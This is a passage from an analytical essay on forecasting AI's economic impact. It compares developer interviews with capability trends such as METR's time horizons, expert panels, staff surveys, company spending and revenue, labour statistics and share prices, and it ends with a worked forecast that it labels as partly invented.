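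Coey's main reply is that companies and inventors will concentrate on whichever tasks are slowing them down, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. A business that had automated nine steps out of ten would have a strong reason to work on the tenth, and AI companies already choose which abilities to train. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, and it relies on more than 40 years of data from before the recent advances. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

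How well this reply works depends on why a step is slow. If an agent can't read handwritten receipts, more research may solve the problem. If a bank insists on accounts signed by a qualified person, the developer has to persuade the bank or the legislature. Developers can say which obstacles they are working on, but a better model will not remove every obstacle.

### Working backward from economic milestones

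Imas told Patel that individual economists' forecasts are not very useful, because the profession has been very bad at forecasting. His example was David Ricardo, who worried in the early nineteenth century that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and new jobs appeared.

Imas proposes starting from an outcome instead. Economists would suppose, for example, that workers' share of national income had fallen to zero or had not changed. They would then model what could have caused that outcome and use the model to decide which data to collect now. Imas works for an AI company, but the method does not require trusting the company's plans.

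The same reasoning can produce questions for developers. The milestones below are examples, and each could have other causes.

| Economic milestone | What might have to happen first | Questions for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses employ half as many bookkeepers by 2032 | Agents handle a typical firm's books alone, and banks accept the results | What will a month of bookkeeping cost? Will you pay for the agent's mistakes? |
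| Workers' share of US income falls from about 55% to 40% by 2050 | Machines build and maintain other machines with little human help | Which steps in making chips, data centres and robots are you trying to automate? |
| The US economy grows by 10% a year | AI speeds up research and construction outside the AI industry | How much computing power will you give to other sciences? Who will run the experiments? |
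| Employment stays near today's level while AI does most tasks | Customers keep paying for a human to be involved | Do you intend to replace the part of the job in which a person deals with the customer? |

Developers can answer only part of each question, and the last milestone depends mostly on customers. Imas thinks many jobs will survive because people value the human part, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis and offering support while software does the paperwork. In one experiment he described, people paid much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. The price of the human-made print fell sharply when there were 500 copies, apparently because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Researchers would need similar experiments on doctors, tutors and accountants to estimate how many jobs this preference could protect.

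Trammell pointed out a gap in the evidence for the second milestone. In the United States, only about half of the value of computers and electronics goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. People still do much of the suppliers' work, even when machines do the final assembly. If developers say they have no plans to automate that work, and the robotics companies say the same, a forecaster has good reason to doubt that workers' share of income will collapse soon, even if every office job on the developers' list is automated on time.

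## How interviews compare with other forecasting evidence

A forecaster who wants to know when an accounting agent will arrive and how it will affect bookkeepers can use test results, forecasting panels, company accounts, labour statistics and share prices as well as interviews with developers. These sources cover different periods and go wrong for different reasons.

| Evidence | What it measures | How far ahead it helps | How it can mislead | Record so far |
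|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with developers | Aims, plans, reasons, unreleased work | Months to about two years | Self-interest, selection, shared assumptions | Mixed; aims are a better guide than dates |
| Capability trends | Success on test tasks | A year or two, if the trend holds | Tasks unlike real work; uncertain human times | Growth continued, then sped up around 2024 |
| Surveys and panels | Beliefs about dates and probabilities | Decades | Wording, selection, shared assumptions | Too low on AI test scores |
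| Spending, hiring and revenue | What companies commit and customers pay | A few years for buildings and chips | Accounting definitions, overbuilding | Established firms mostly invest as planned |
| Usage and labour statistics | Who uses AI and who has work | Hardly at all | Narrow questions, other causes | Small overall effect on jobs by late 2025 |
| Financial markets | Expected profits | Years to decades, without dates | Mood, competition, interest rates | Far too high on internet companies in 2000 |

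### Trends in what AI can do

The best-known trend is METR's, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

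In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The main advantage of such a trend over an interview is that outsiders can test the models themselves instead of taking a company's word.

But models get harder to measure as they improve. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the November figure comes from a new set that includes much longer tasks. Long tasks are expensive to prepare because somebody has to pay people to spend days on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that even for the older set, METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks and had to use an expert's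 estimate.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, kept the tasks fixed and allowed for uncertainty about how long they take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

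In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra extended the trend and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from different tasks, so nobody can say whether that prediction was right.

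Nguyen and Fithian raise the subtler problem that a straight line on METR's chart does not mean AI's ability has grown at a steady pace. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

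For an economist, the main worry is that the tasks are unlike most jobs, since they come with clear instructions and a computer can mark most of them. METR has also tried tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

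### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys can ask about dates too distant to forecast by extrapolating trends, but their answers have changed substantially. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers may have learned from recent progress, but the new date, then 24 years away, also fits a long-standing tendency to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

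A panel that questions the same people repeatedly can at least show who changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs such a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

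The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. The panel's median forecasts for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year were between three and four hours. METR measured a horizon of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Specialist knowledge has not made forecasts much more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament with 172 questions on AI and other subjects, such as bioweapons and renewable energy. By mid-2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and that both groups underestimated progress on three AI tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, begun in 2021, in which professional forecasters' predictions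 were too low and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

These errors are only a weak reason to suspect that the panel's long-range dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an AI system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A system could do very well in tests for years before it met that standard.

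The results are easy to misquote because the headline date of 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts' forecast gave a 75% chance by 2065. If one person held these beliefs, they would consider AGI more likely than not only by the late 2050s, because they would also see a 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. The forecasts are also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted answers to a question of this kind.

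Panels are most useful to an interviewer when they show which evidence would settle a disagreement. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with the institute, based on the forecasts of eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts said 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters rose to 18%. Success on day-long tasks would not have changed the forecasts much, since many respondents already expected it.

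The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what would follow. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption of threefold acceleration. These numbers are only suggestive because they come from 18 people, but they are a good reason for interviewers to ask developers about month-long projects.

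### What Anthropic's staff expect

Interviewers usually talk to people inside the industry, whose expectations are very different from everyone else's. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

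Among both staff and US adults, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost the same in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and public do not seem to hold different theories of the labour market. When they put each person's answers into an economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults. Both figures are far above the growth that Karger and colleagues' respondents forecast directly, so the estimates depend on the choice of model as well as the answers.

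Anthropic's staff may know about unreleased systems, or they may have joined because they already expected a great deal from AI. Their experience of using AI at work also differs. Among those who do, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. A programmer who has seen such a speedup may expect accountants to see one soon. The survey cannot show whether that expectation is right, but it does show that opinions vary widely and that Anthropic's staff are at one end of the range, so interviewing only them would miss the rest.

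### What spending and revenue reveal

A company risks more by spending money than by talking. If it orders $10 billion of chips for automated research and is wrong, it may lose most of the money, so the order is good evidence of what the company believes.

A company's chip order isn't evidence that its beliefs about automated research are right, because a company with false beliefs would buy the same chips. The company may not even think success is likely. If automated research would be worth $200 billion to it, a 10% chance of success is worth $20 billion, so it could reasonably spend $10 billion on chips while expecting to fail.

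The same chips can train a new model or serve customers. A forecaster who sees only a chip order does not know which use is planned, but an interviewer can ask the developer. The developer's financial accounts, in turn, can show that a plan described in an interview has no funding.

Data centres take a long time to build, so construction figures are among the few company data that help with forecasts several years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030, in line with International Energy Agency projections. Hiring data are harder to interpret. At the top 15 technology companies, the share of new recruits with no more than a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% in 2025, which some panellists blamed on AI and others on the wider economy.

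Revenue shows what customers will pay for now, but it is less solid evidence than it looks, because the reported figure can depend on how sales are counted. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the usual figure was $20 billion lower. The larger figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. At the end of November, the *Wall Street Journal* put the figure at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months.

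Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes on $20 to OpenAI. One accounting method counts $100 of revenue and the other counts $20, though the purchase is the same. A forecaster who wrote down $70 billion for OpenAI in September and $50 billion in November would have recorded a 29% fall that never happened. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with a figure from Anthropic would be just as misleading unless the forecaster first converted both to the same accounting method.

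### Usage and labour statistics

Figures on who uses AI and who has lost work come closest to what an economist wants to know, but they describe the recent past. They also depend on what is counted. In October 2025, *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) compared two measures of how many American businesses use AI. A Census Bureau survey found about 10%, but it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which might exclude a firm that uses it for its own bookkeeping. The payments company Ramp found 44% by counting paid AI subscriptions among its customers, who may be unusually keen on technology.

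Chandar concluded that AI's effect on total employment was probably still small. But a study he co-wrote found that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs at the same firms. Comparing jobs within a firm rules out many other explanations, such as a bad year for the whole company, but it is not an experiment. A Danish study found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not.

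Usage data can show how far businesses' use of AI lags behind what it can do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot, and estimated that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. People made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from work that a chatbot cannot do at all, the main obstacles the paper names are privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems. The savings are simulated and the usage covers one company's product, so the gap is only approximate, but it is still better evidence about adoption than another interview with an engineer would be.

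### What share prices can add

Investors lose money when they are wrong, and prices respond to news within minutes. Since Anthropic's recent share sale (mentioned in Newsroom America), forecasters can follow a frontier AI company's share price every day.

A price alone does not show why investors value a company as they do. They might value it at $1 trillion because they are sure it will be worth that much, or because they see a 10% chance of $10 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. An economist would plan very differently in each case. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies raise revenue without adding staff.

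Share prices also measure profits, which can fall while the benefits to everyone else rise. If five companies sell equally good accounting agents, competition may push the price close to the cost of running them. Small businesses would then save a great deal, but shareholders would earn little. In 2000 investors were right that the internet would change the economy, but the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value in under three years.

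Long-term interest rates avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on which company wins. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save, and businesses would borrow more to invest. Both would push interest rates up. But large government deficits can also raise rates, so a forecaster can't attribute a rise to AI without other evidence.

### Why 25 interviews are not 25 observations

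With so much other evidence, a forecaster has to decide how heavily to weigh a set of interviews. Counting the people is a poor way to do it. Suppose 25 researchers each estimate when an AI system will do a month-long project, and their errors are correlated because they read the same papers, work at the same few companies and assume that the same chips will arrive. The number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

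n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. With 25 people and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, this comes to

25 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) = 25/13 ≈ 1.9.

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own, and at a correlation of 0.5 the two are equally large. Averaging cancels the personal parts but not the shared part. If one person's typical error is two years, the average of 25 answers would typically be wrong by about five months if the answers were independent, and by about 17 months at a correlation of 0.5. Interviewing a thousand people from the same circle would hardly improve on that, because at this correlation the average of any number of answers is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

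A shared mistake moves all the answers in the same direction, so they can agree closely and all be wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the transcripts. Interviewing a few people from elsewhere adds far more information than interviewing more of the researchers' colleagues. Five chip suppliers whose errors were unrelated to the researchers' but correlated with one another at 0.5 would count as about 1.7 independent answers, nearly doubling the total number of independent answers.

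Different kinds of evidence overlap too. One of the frontier researchers Field and colleagues interviewed based a prediction on METR's time horizons. A forecaster who combined that prediction with METR's trend would count the same data twice.

The formula applies to estimates, such as dates and probabilities, but not to reasons. If one engineer explains that a new data centre will have no power connection until July, a forecaster can check the claim, and interviewing 24 more engineers would add little.

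### The case for trends alone

Some forecasters would leave the interviews out because a trend in test results already includes the average effect of past discoveries, delays and changes of plan. If AI companies typically make one important discovery a year, news of this year's discovery is no reason to forecast above the trend. Developers nearly always have a promising new method to describe, and a forecaster who raised the forecast for each one would usually overestimate progress.

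Clever arguments that AI progress will depart from its trend have a poor record. In early 2025 there were good arguments that progress would speed up sharply because companies were about to do far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought this might bring time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but it did not jump. *METR Time Horizons* made the opposite prediction, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That prediction has not done well so far either, as time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026.

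However, the trend has already changed once, without any warning in the data. According to the same article, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Over two years, the older rate gives a ninefold increase and the newer one a hundredfold increase, so a forecast based on the older rate would have been too low by a factor of about eleven.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* says that breakthroughs like the one that made models much better at logical thinking are hard to anticipate. But it adds that some insiders have hinted at a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training. An interviewer can ask whether the method works only in small experiments, how much computing power the company has assigned to it and which project it replaced.

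Even exceptional access leaves some of these questions open. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Interviews with Anthropic's researchers could help explain why they favour one interpretation, though the same secrecy limits what they can tell an outsider.

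A reasonable compromise is to start from the trend and depart from it only when developers describe a specific change, including its date and the resources assigned to it. Their general confidence about the future should not affect the forecast, and their guesses about how many businesses use AI should not either, since business surveys measure that directly.

### A forecast from trend, interviews and spending

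Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a forecaster wants to predict when the best public model will reach a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, on METR's November set of tasks. The trend in time horizons is real, but the interviews and accounts in this example are invented.

From 27 hours, the time horizon must grow 6.2-fold, which takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend gets there nine and a half months after METR's November update, in early September 2027.

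Researchers at all the leading companies then tell interviewers that new data centres are late. From January to June 2027, the companies plan to move chips from training to paying customers, and the researchers expect progress at half the usual speed. Six months at that speed would delay the work by three months, moving the date to early December. The researchers may all be repeating the same rumour about the same supplier, so the forecaster gives the slowdown only a 50% chance.

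Next, the forecaster checks the companies' spending and finds in their accounts that chip payments due in January have moved to July. If such a change is three times as likely when a slowdown is coming as when one isn't, the chance of a slowdown rises from 50% to 75%. If the payments had gone ahead on time, similar reasoning might have lowered the chance to 25%.

The forecast is therefore a 75% chance of a slowdown, with arrival around early December 2027, and a 25% chance of no slowdown, with arrival around early September. The doubling time is also uncertain, and a range of three to five months would put arrival anywhere from mid-July 2027 to late March 2028. The forecaster should record the version of METR's tasks, because a later revision could make the forecast look right or wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

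An economist should not use December 2027 in a model as the date when AI can do a month of a bookkeeper's work. If Naam's 33-fold gap between estimated time horizons and OpenAI's internal work also held at a 50% success rate, closing it would take about five more doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. That would move the date to mid-2029, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. Every few months, interviewers could ask OpenAI and Google for their internal figures and the reasons their agents fail on real work.
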